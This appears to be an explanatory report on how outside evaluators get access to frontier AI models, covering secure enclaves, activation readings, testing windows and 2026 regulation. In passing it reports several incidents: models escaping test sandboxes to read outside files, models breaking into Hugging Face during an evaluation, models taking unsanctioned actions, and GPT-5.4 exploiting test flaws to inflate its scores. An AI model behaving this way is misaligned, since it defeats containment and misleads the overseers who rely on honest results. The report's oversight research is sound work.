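The developer can limit the service to the agreed task, log every session, and make accounts expire automatically. Hurel and colleagues recommend all three controls, among others.

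Evaluators give up some secrecy in return, because the developer can see their prompts and much of their method. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that without privacy for evaluators, it is difficult to trust their independence or their results. A developer might accidentally train on the test questions. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence that test questions had leaked into the training data of about half of the 31 models it examined.

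### A secured room

Evaluators could instead work at the developer's premises on a computer with no outside connection, while the developer checks whatever they take away. Apollo Research has mentioned preventing theft by using a "secure room (SCIF)", the kind of facility where US officials handle classified material.

The room suits exploratory work because evaluators can look at one layer, notice something odd and examine another without asking the developer to approve new code each time.

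The developer owns the computers the evaluators use, so it could watch them work. It also can't erase what the evaluators remember, such as the number of layers in the model. Whoever checks the evaluators' notes for trade secrets could also remove an embarrassing finding. The contract should limit this check to security and let the evaluators state publicly that the developer withheld something.

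### Protected hardware

A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted, so even the company operating the machine can't read it. The chip also produces a signed fingerprint, or hash, of the software running in the enclave, and this fingerprint changes if the software does. Before sending in any secrets, evaluators and developers can both compare it with the fingerprint of software they have reviewed.

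In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluations of a proprietary frontier-class model, in Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a non-profit that audits AI, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute each tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with secret prompts. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. One side rents the protected machine. This gives it no special power except the ability to switch the machine off.
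2. Both sides check the fingerprint of the software.
3. Each side can upload a mock version of its material, so that the other can write code to work with it.
4. Both upload their real material. They can black out secret parts of their code, but the hidden parts may use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve the code, the machine runs it and sends the results to whichever side they agreed on.

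The pilot fell short of this design in several ways. Nobody could check all the hidden code, because Google would have had to rewrite much of Gemini's software to use only open-source components. AVERI accepted this limitation. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild some of the system software to confirm its fingerprint. Google's own services signed and verified the proof of what the machine was running, so the evaluators partly relied on the company they were testing.

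According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers from its test, and it gave Google a confidential report. Neither AVERI nor Google published a safety score.

The pilot was still a large step beyond a 2024 trial by Anthropic and AISI, which tested GPT-2, an old public model, on five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes that the earlier trial involved only public material. The Gemini pilot protected the evaluators' prompts, but it gave them no deeper access to the model because it returned answers rather than activations.

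### Reading internals inside protected hardware

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, proposes using the same kind of hardware to let evaluators study a model's internals. It is aimed at problems that queries can't reliably detect, such as suppressed abilities, hidden mechanisms and dangerous knowledge that the developer failed to remove. The design has three parts:

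- Protected hardware runs the model and the evaluators' analysis together.
- A standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the analysis useful signals from inside the model but never the raw weights.
- A controlled exit limits what leaves the machine, and so how much of the model anyone could extract.

The paper proposes three setups that distribute trust differently among those involved, in the hope that more developers will find one acceptable. The hardware is ready for use, according to the paper, but the interface is still a design that someone has to build and test.

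Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a similar system and tested parts of it. Its interface would let evaluators record activations, steer the model, compute gradients with respect to the input, and see which of the model's specialised parts, called experts, handle each token. None of this gives evaluators the weights, although gradients and activations can reveal some information about them.

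McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, describe a trial on GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion weights. Their company, Tinfoil, supplied the protected environment. The trial showed that vLLM-Lens, an open-source tool from AISI, can record activations on protected hardware, though the protection made the readings about 33% slower.

That figure doesn't include the slowdown from taking the readings. A GPU normally replays a recorded list of instructions for each token, but vLLM-Lens has to turn this shortcut off, which slows the model even without protection. In timings that seem to come from a different model, an ordinary unprotected run took 0.445 seconds, and a protected run with readings took 2.168 seconds, almost five times as long. Keeping the shortcut on for layers that nobody is reading might recover some of the lost speed.

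Security specialists are more cautious than the ICML paper about whether the technology is ready. ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, considers the technology very difficult to use securely and short of mature software. Meta used protected AMD and Nvidia chips to process WhatsApp messages with AI, and Trail of Bits found 28 problems when it audited the system, including eight high-severity ones that could have let attackers get around its privacy guarantees (*What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference*, 2026). The chips may well be ready, but an evaluation system built on them would need its own audit before a developer trusted it with frontier weights.

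Evaluators must also decide on their analysis before they see any data, which makes it harder to follow up on a surprising finding. *Auditor in a box* suggests putting a trusted language model inside the protected machine as a go-between. The model could read both sides' secrets and release only the answer they had agreed to share. Both sides would have to trust the model's judgement, and a developer might worry that the evaluators' material could manipulate it.

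*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges a gap between the secure infrastructure that is possible and what organisations have built. Neither of the 2026 trials gave an outside evaluator the activations of a closed model.

### Tests that the developer runs and the evaluator witnesses

A developer that won't allow any of this could run the test itself while evaluators watch. The evaluators would write the plan, choose the prompts and decide in advance what would count as a bad result. The developer's engineers would then run everything on their usual systems.

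Evaluators can withhold the prompts until the day of the test so that the developer can't prepare for them. If they give the developer a fingerprint of the prompts beforehand, they can later prove that they didn't change the test to get a worse result.

Evaluators can also ask to see a random sample of results reproduced. Suppose the developer has altered 10% of 5,000 results. Repeating 50 of them would expose at least one alteration 99.5% of the time (1 − 0.9^50). If the developer has altered only 2%, the chance falls to 64%. Repeating results doesn't help if the developer uses the wrong model both times.

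### Activation readings on 5,000 prompts

Suppose evaluators want to know how strongly a closed model represents each of 5,000 prompts as a test. The prompts average 500 tokens. The model has 80 layers, and each layer produces 8,192 two-byte activations per token. These numbers are invented but plausible for a large model.

| What the evaluators take away | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Every layer, every token | 5,000 × 500 × 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 3.3 terabytes |
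| One layer, last token of each prompt | 5,000 × 8,192 × 2 bytes | 82 megabytes |
| One probe score per prompt | 5,000 × 2 bytes | 10 kilobytes |

The full set of readings is larger than the 2 terabytes of weights in the earlier theft example. Transferring the readings out of the building at 1 megabyte per second would take 38 days, so a transfer limit low enough to frustrate a thief would also block the evaluators.

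The 82 megabytes of readings from one layer would take 82 seconds to send. A dishonest evaluator who filled all 82 megabytes with stolen weights would have about one part in 24,000 of the model. A cap on outgoing data therefore protects the weights even when nobody can tell what the data contain. It doesn't protect smaller secrets, such as a description of the architecture, which might fit in a few kilobytes.

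| Arrangement | What leaves | What someone could reconstruct from it | What the evaluators take on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service on the developer's machines | 82 megabytes of raw readings, or 3.3 terabytes if the developer allows it | The width of the layer; the general subject of the prompts; possibly some last-layer weights, if word scores leave too | That this is the right model, that the readings are genuine, and that the developer won't use the prompts |
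| Secured room | About 10 kilobytes of scores, plus notes that pass the developer's check | Very little from the scores; parts of the architecture from memory | That this is the right model, and that the check removes only secrets |
| Protected hardware | About 10 kilobytes of scores | Almost nothing about the weights, if the approved code works as intended | The chip maker, any code they couldn't inspect, whoever verifies the proof, and that these are the right weights |
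| Developer-run test with witnesses | About 10 kilobytes of scores | Almost nothing about the weights | Everything they didn't see for themselves, including which model ran |

The smaller outputs limit later analysis. Evaluators who receive only scores would have to negotiate another run to use a better probe they built later, but with the raw readings they could apply it to the same data.

A summary of the scores could hide the finding. If the probe gives 4,950 prompts a score of 0.1 and the other 50 a score of 0.9, the average is 0.108, which is close to the average for a model that never suspects anything. Evaluators should insist on a score for every prompt. All 5,000 scores take up only 10 kilobytes.

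### The wrong model

A developer could supply a safer model than the one it plans to release. It could also make an honest mistake, as may have happened with the misconfigured version of GPT-5.5 that AISI received.

A fingerprint of the weights can show that the same file ran throughout a test, but not that customers will get that file. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing results from protected hardware in a public registry, so that customers can check whether the model they are using is the one auditors tested. For this to work, the system serving customers must also provide proof of which model it is running. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that special hardware could also prove that a developer ran particular tests at regular intervals during training.

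Even harmless changes to the weights alter their fingerprint, so if a developer compresses the model to make it cheaper to run, someone has to decide whether the old results still apply. Evaluators also need to check the filters and the system prompt, because changes to these can alter the product while the weights stay the same.

Without such hardware, evaluators can send the same prompts to the test version and the released product and compare the answers. Hurel and colleagues list this kind of behavioural fingerprinting as a risk to developers. The comparison should reveal a completely different model, but would probably miss one that differs only on rare inputs, for the same reason that random queries miss backdoors.

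### The missing signal

Even an interface that works correctly might omit activations that evaluators need. *vLLM-Lens* reads and changes only the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to. Its developers recommend other tools for some purposes. The choice of layer also matters, as it did in the search for Claude Haiku 3.5's planted goal.

Evaluators can test the interface before relying on it by running an auditing game, in which the developer plants a behaviour in a copy of the model and a team tries to find it using only the permitted signals. If the team fails, then finding nothing in the real model is only weak evidence that nothing is there.

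### A breach at the evaluator

Meta had shared LLaMA with approved outside researchers before its weights leaked onto a public file-sharing network in 2023. An evaluator that holds 82 megabytes of readings rather than the weights can't cause a leak on that scale, but it may have other things worth stealing, such as login credentials or a list of prompts that defeat the safeguards.

Hurel and colleagues assign all their technical controls, including multifactor authentication and hardware security keys, to the developer, but evaluators need these protections on their own systems too. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* reports that when Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, the two sides first had to discuss how to secure access on the European side. A small evaluator may not be able to afford the security a developer demands, which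 is a good reason to prefer arrangements that give it less to protect.

### Running out of time

Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. AISI's tool completed a full evaluation of Kimi-K2.5, which has a trillion weights, in less than five minutes. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements, code review and coordination between people now delay double-blind tests more than hardware does.

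Evaluators who have less than a week, as Apollo and AISI did with Claude Sonnet 4.5, could easily spend all of it waiting for lawyers. Developers and evaluators should sign the contracts, review the code and rehearse on an older model before the new one is ready. A mock version of the interface would let evaluators fix most of their bugs in advance.

Some delays will still happen, and they may force the evaluators to drop the activation readings and rely on queries. The evaluators should list the tests they planned but didn't run, because otherwise readers may assume that a finding used all the access granted in the contract.

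## What laboratories, evaluators and governments do now

Outside evaluators of the newest closed models usually get more access than ordinary customers. In 2026, several could read a model's reasoning or test a version with some safeguards switched off, and a few saw internal company information. No outsider in the cases below is confirmed to have read a closed model's activations or computed its gradients. Most evaluators had less time than the EU's Code of Practice suggests.

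### Access to the latest models

Anthropic offers its strongest model under two names, Fable and Mythos, which are the same underlying model according to its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. The results of a capability test on Mythos therefore also apply to Fable, but the results of a safeguard test don't.

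METR's tests of these models have relied increasingly on information from Anthropic. In June, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but they were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly based on a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic.

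By September, information from Anthropic had become the main evidence. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on scores from 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire that Anthropic filled in, an interview with a staff member, and background knowledge of earlier models. It also ran a few extra tests during ten business days of API access with the model's reasoning visible. METR (2026) had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5 too, and warned that this work wasn't meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own policies or to assess the model's alignment.

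METR (2026) wrote its observations on Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, using API access and some information from Anthropic. It tested a snapshot that it calls "Model 3 Early" elsewhere, so the released model may behave differently.

OpenAI gave outside testers several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes one version with the biology filters off, an unreleased "railfree" version with no biology safeguards at all, and others with every safeguard running. SecureBio received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

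Testing with the filters off revealed a weakness that tests of the finished product would have missed. SecureBio asked the models to help evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In every version with full safeguards, the filters blocked all the requests. With the filters off, the first version of Astra refused only 2.1% of them, whereas earlier models tested in the same way had refused them all. The filters were therefore almost the only barrier to getting this help from Astra. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused 100%. That result is somewhat less reassuring because OpenAI knew which test the model had failed. Testing with new requests would show whether the fix was general.

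AISI also tested Astra with safeguards off. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that both models solved a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. AISI notes that the results don't reflect what the public can get from the released products.

There is less to report about Google. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. The pilot examined the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. The report doesn't show what evaluators received for Gemini 4, Google's flagship at the end of the year.

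Outside evaluators can test an open-weight model such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 without the developer's permission once the weights are public, but by then their results can't affect the decision to release it. Before the release, they needed Z.ai's permission, just as evaluators of closed models need Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

In the table, "not confirmed" means that the evidence cited here doesn't settle the matter. It doesn't mean that the developer refused.

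| Model | Evaluator | Time | Reasoning | Reduced-safeguard version | Fine-tuning | Activations or gradients | Details of the filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
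| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days | Yes | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | 15 weekdays | Not confirmed | Yes, two kinds | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | AISI | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Yes, cyber safeguards off | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| GPT-5.6 | AISI | Several rounds | The monitor's, at least | Yes, cyber filters off | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Policy wording and immediate feedback on what was flagged |
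| Google's best internal models, early 2026 | METR | Within a one-month exercise | Yes | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Gemini 4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |
| GLM-5.3, after release | Anyone | No limit | Yes | Testers can make one | Yes | Yes | None on a tester's own machine |

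Most of the confirmed access to closed models falls within AL1, the lowest of the three levels that Charnock and colleagues propose. Even AL1 requires at least 20 business days. In its work on GPT-5.6, AISI could also see what the filters had flagged, which belongs to AL2.

Because many entries are unconfirmed, a reader can't tell, for example, whether METR lacked fine-tuning access to Opus 5.5, or had it and didn't need it for a test of research skills. Developers could fix this with little effort by publishing a row like these for every outside evaluation.

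### What the developers' own staff can use

Developers test their own models with tools that outsiders rarely get. As cheema describes, Anthropic used interpretability tools to review its audits of Mythos 5.2, and it had earlier steered the activations of Mythos Preview. METR's summaries for the system cards describe nothing comparable, though METR was studying research ability, which doesn't require such tools. The difference in access matters more for an evaluator like Apollo, which looks for deception.

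OpenAI says that since GPT-5 it has given METR and Apollo access to its models' reasoning traces when they need them to assess deception, sandbagging or awareness of being tested. In GPT-5.5's traces, Apollo often found reasoning that the task might be a test.

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and let evaluators from METR work inside the company. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced "employee-like access" for the team, to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand about its systems. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the six have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and access to internal tools. It is unconfirmed whether those tools include any for reading activations.

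The terms on which METR can publish have also changed. METR wrote the first draft of its summaries for the Claude system cards, and Anthropic could then review and edit them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the report Anthropic had written, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. Under the October arrangement, Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*), but it can still require METR to remove some sensitive information.

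Anthropic used that power heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect confidential information that might help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

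METR clearly learned more from inside Anthropic. Its September observations on Mythos 5.2 referred readers to the October assessment because that one drew on much more internal information. The public has to trust METR's account of much of that information, which is better than having to trust Anthropic's, since METR doesn't sell the model. But METR reports that much of what Anthropic redacted could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it.

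### How long evaluators get

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that developers and evaluators had disclosed by April 2026. miclchen compiled the list with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and spot-checked it. These are some of the entries.

| Model | Release | Evaluator | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week for most of the work |
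| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

Many outside evaluations have no published duration, so the list may not be representative. Evaluators who receive a model a week before launch have less than a week to test it, because the developer needs the results before launch day.

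Testers told Axios in the summer of 2026 that their testing time had been cut sharply, in some cases from weeks to days. The disclosed figures are mixed. METR's time with Anthropic's models rose from about a week in early 2025 to ten business days in September 2026, and SecureBio's time with OpenAI's rose from 8 days for GPT-5.5 to 19 for GPT-6.2 Astra, counting weekends. AISI's time with Anthropic's models fell from 8 days for Opus 4.5 to 3 working days for Opus 4.6. The complaint may well be true of testers whose testing times haven't been published.

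A total can also obscure how little time evaluators have with launch candidates. SecureBio sent its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra after five weekdays. OpenAI supplied updated launch candidates on 6 November, which left six weekdays, counting that day, to test them before the final report.

An evaluator with too little time may decline to assess a model, as Apollo did with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received one checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another two days later, and the model launched on 5 February. Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment, and Anthropic recorded this in the system card. Apollo was right to decline, because a rushed assessment might have found nothing wrong, and many readers would have taken that as a sign of safety. But declining protected Apollo's credibility more than it protected the public,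 since the model launched anyway.

Some evaluators think the weeks before release are the wrong time to test. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, arguing that a capable misaligned model could already do harm during training or internal tests. OpenAI's models had just broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety evaluation. An outside test that starts ten days before launch would be too late to prevent that kind of incident.

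### Government testers

AISI has tested frontier models since November 2023, and its work now covers several kinds of risk. OpenAI lists two AISI evaluations of GPT-6 Astra, one of its alignment and one of how well people can monitor its reasoning, and an alignment evaluation by Apollo.

AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5 and strengthened it by writing software that applied it automatically across long tasks. The result therefore shows what a skilled and well-equipped attacker can do. OpenAI warns that a test can overstate a risk if it gives the attacker too large a budget.

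The US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST. It had one week to test Claude Opus 4.5, including at least two or three days of red-teaming, and another week for Opus 4.6. Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given both institutes versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully protected, along with the scores its filters assigned to the testers' attempts and documents on how the safeguards worked. This lets testers see which layer stopped an attack and concentrate on the weakest one. They still can't change the weights or look inside the model.

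A company can also withhold a model from a government tester. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reports that AISI didn't receive Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September 2026, the first time Anthropic had left it out of pre-release testing. The *Financial Times* had reported that similar US organisations got access, and that British officials saw signs of a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. The UK government responded that AISI still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before.

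Anthropic hadn't explained the decision when ITPro published its article. One possible reason is an earlier incident in which Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions during an AISI test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that investigators found no real-world harm, but that Anthropic then paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened its containment and monitoring. METR's access to Mythos 5.1 doesn't rule this out, because METR was testing research skills rather than hacking. Nationality alone is a weaker explanation, because AISI was allowed to test Mythos 5 even though that model had been restricted to selected US organisations.

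### What the rules require

The EU has the most detailed rules. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and the Code of Practice is a voluntary way to show compliance. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, but Meta has declined to.

Appendix 3.4 of the Code covers the resources evaluators need, including access to a model's reasoning and, where appropriate, its activations, gradients and logits. Apollo Research reads this list of adequate access as applying to a developer's in-house evaluators. The appendix describes at least 20 business days of evaluation time as appropriate for most risks and methods. Appendix 3.5 also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or signatories can't find anyone qualified. Apollo wants official guidance on what "state of the art" access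 means in Appendix 3.5.

The Code is clearer about what happens after release. Measure 3.5 commits signatories to giving enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of a model, to its reasoning, and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for models similar to safe ones applies here too. This is more than ordinary query access but less than white-box access.

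None of the windows confirmed above reaches 20 business days, which suggests that pre-release testing by outsiders is often shorter than the Code's drafters thought it should be. This doesn't prove that any company has broken its commitments, because the figure is a guide and a developer could rely on other evaluations with longer windows to satisfy the Code.

The AI Act itself gives the European Commission a stronger power. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a model to investigate a serious risk, or when it lacks the information to judge compliance. It can appoint independent experts and can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could enforce these rules from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could therefore demand white-box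 access to a closed model, although an outside evaluator has no right to it.

American state laws require disclosure instead. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a model, to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A developer could comply by reporting that no outsider had tested the model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has broadly similar requirements. Neither law gives anyone the right to test a model or inspect its internals.

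In June 2026, a federal executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could get access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The White House then kept the framework secret. Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, writes that the White House wouldn't disclose which companies the framework covers, what criteria the evaluators use or who gets early access. Londoño, who writes for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that some details could help attackers but sees no reason to hide basic definitions and criteria. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

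Londoño is right about the definitions. An attacker gains little from knowing which models the framework covers, but without that knowledge outsiders can't tell whether a release went through the process. They also can't tell whether the government's testers get access to a model's reasoning, to versions with reduced safeguards, or only to an API.

The framework may also be less voluntary than its name suggests. In June, the government used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for more than two weeks. An October analysis in Lawfare called the overall result a licensing system in practice. If so, federal testers could probably get deeper access by pressing for it, but companies would have no published rule on how much access they had to provide.

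Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. On 3 December, Reuters reported that six of them, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before the standards they will audit against are set.

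| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Does it require outside testing? | Does it require access beyond queries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Enforceable since August | When the Commission decides to evaluate a model | Yes, if the Commission requests it |
| EU Code, Appendices 3.4 and 3.5 | Voluntary commitment by signatories | Yes, with exceptions | Yes, where appropriate; unclear how much for outsiders |
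| EU Code, Measure 3.5 | Voluntary commitment by signatories | It requires access for outsiders after release, with an exception | Yes: reasoning and the least protected version |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No, only disclosure | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect in January 2027 | No, only disclosure | No |
| US testing framework | Voluntary and secret | Government testing of models before release | Unknown |
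| White House Accord | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December | Yes, by an auditor or evaluator | Not confirmed |

### The dispute over voluntary access

Most outside testing still depends on developers agreeing to it. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators therefore "have to stay on their good side", and he blames this dependence for short testing windows and limited access. Testers also complained to Axios that they often share a single API connection with other testers and soon reach its usage cap, so they can't run large evaluations in the time they have.

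Developers give several reasons for limiting access. Anthropic says some information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, says that detailed documents about safeguards could help people defeat them, and that few outside organisations can yet do rigorous and secure assessments. It wants the depth of each assessment to depend on the model, the risk and the assessor's qualifications. Charnock and colleagues add that supervising outsiders takes scarce staff time, and that an evaluator who works for several companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

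The security worries have some basis. METR disclosed two incidents in 2026, one in which attackers stole an API key for public models and another in which they systematically probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. The models under test also pose a risk. In outside testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its isolated test environment to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity.

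These are good reasons to control access to activations, filter designs and models without safeguards. They are much weaker reasons to give an evaluator three days instead of twenty, since an evaluator who can be trusted with a model for three days can usually be trusted for longer. Short windows seem to have more to do with release schedules, and usage caps with the cost of computing. A developer could extend the windows and raise the caps without revealing anything new about the model.

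More access wouldn't solve every problem evaluators face. Chris Canal of EquiStamp, an evaluation company, told Axios that a harder hacking test would require buying undisclosed software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face has stressed that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too.

It is hard to tell how much dependence on developers affects what evaluators publish. SecureBio reported an embarrassing weakness in Astra, Apollo declined to assess Opus 4.6, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted much of its evidence. These are signs of independence, but the public wouldn't know if an evaluator had softened or left out a finding. METR is unpaid under its agreement to assess Anthropic's models for the system cards, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. It shouldn't need a developer's money, but it needs a developer's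 permission to test a model before release. An auditor whom a company hires under the White House Accord could depend on the company for both money and permission.

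## Stating a finding that matches the access behind it

Suppose evaluators spend 40 hours attacking a hosted model and never get past its safeguards. "Our testers found no jailbreak in 40 hours" describes their own work. "The model resists jailbreaks" is a prediction about other people's attempts, and "the model is safe to release" adds a judgement about how much risk is acceptable. Chouldechova and colleagues call these descriptive, inferential and evaluative claims. Evaluators overstate a result when they use their own attempts to predict other people's without explaining why the two should be similar.

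### Three kinds of claim

In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI divides evaluation claims into three kinds, each of which needs its own set-up. The examples in this table are invented.

| Claim | Example | Set-up it needs | Evidence to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | "The model can write working exploits for known flaws" | The strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably build | Tools, budget, cost, and why the set-up represents such a user |
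| Safeguard strength | "The safeguards withstand a criminal group with $20,000" | The strongest credible attack by that attacker | Which safeguards were running, how the testers attacked, and with what budget |
| Comparison | "Model A writes better exploits than model B" | The same tasks, scoring and budget for both models | The shared set-up and its known limitations |

A test that suits one claim can be poor evidence for another. For example, evaluators may keep a comparison between two models fair by running both in the same simple harness, the software that gives a model tools, stores its progress and retries failed steps. Both models might do much better with a harness built for them, and their scores would then be too low to support claims about what they can do.

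Comparisons also fail when the numbers measure different things. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. Similarly, if attacks developed on a stand-in succeed 5% of the time against model A, and attacks developed directly on model B succeed 20% of the time, that doesn't show that A is safer.

OpenAI's three kinds leave out claims about a model's inclinations, such as its willingness to deceive. For these, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers state their safety claims and that outside evaluators try to verify or falsify them and report publicly. This approach would suit other kinds of evaluation too, because a claim is harder to broaden after the test if everyone has read it beforehand.

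Government guidance covers only part of the problem. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and written for a group of nine countries and the EU, asks evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, because that definition limits what they can claim afterwards. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, ISED, says they should also name the contexts to which their results apply. But the network's document does not cover safeguard testing or the interpretation of results, where unequal access causes the most trouble.

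### Why a score needs a budget

The AISI test mentioned earlier used a cyber range, a simulated computer network on which testers measure how far an attacker can get. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. A 59% gain would take a model from 10 completed steps of an attack to about 16. AISI expects budgets above 100 million tokens to bring further gains, especially for recent models.

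An evaluator who stopped at 10 million tokens would have reported the same model as a much weaker attacker. The accurate wording is "completed 16 steps with 100 million tokens and was still improving". Readers may take "can complete 16 steps" to mean that 16 is the limit.

AISI saw the same pattern on a set of separate cyber tasks. Models solved about 8% of them only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones. A budget that was adequate for last year's model may therefore understate what this year's model can do.

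A low token budget can still be useful for comparisons. AISI caps some of its tests at 2.5 million tokens because, without the cap, models succeed too often for it to estimate the longest task they can manage. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do.

A score is a lower bound on capability only if the successes are real. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of its successes came from exploiting flaws in the tests, and removing those successes cut the estimate to about 6 hours. Evaluators should publish both figures so that readers can see how much the estimate depends on the reviewers' judgement.

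OpenAI also recommends reporting the expected cost of each success, because a low success rate can be falsely reassuring. If an attempt costs $50 and 2% of attempts work, a success costs $2,500 on average. The criminal group in the earlier threat model, which has $20,000, could afford eight successes.

### What to add when access is unequal

OpenAI's list of what to report has six items: the claim, the content of the tests, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the validity checks. A reader could have all six and still not know whether the result applies to an attacker with different access. Evaluators of closed models should therefore add:

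- the attacker the test represents
- the access the testers had
- the access that attacker would have
- how the testers bridged the difference, if they did

The last item might be a set of attacks developed on open models, or a version of the target with its safeguards removed. Sometimes evaluators will have to report that they did not bridge the gap.

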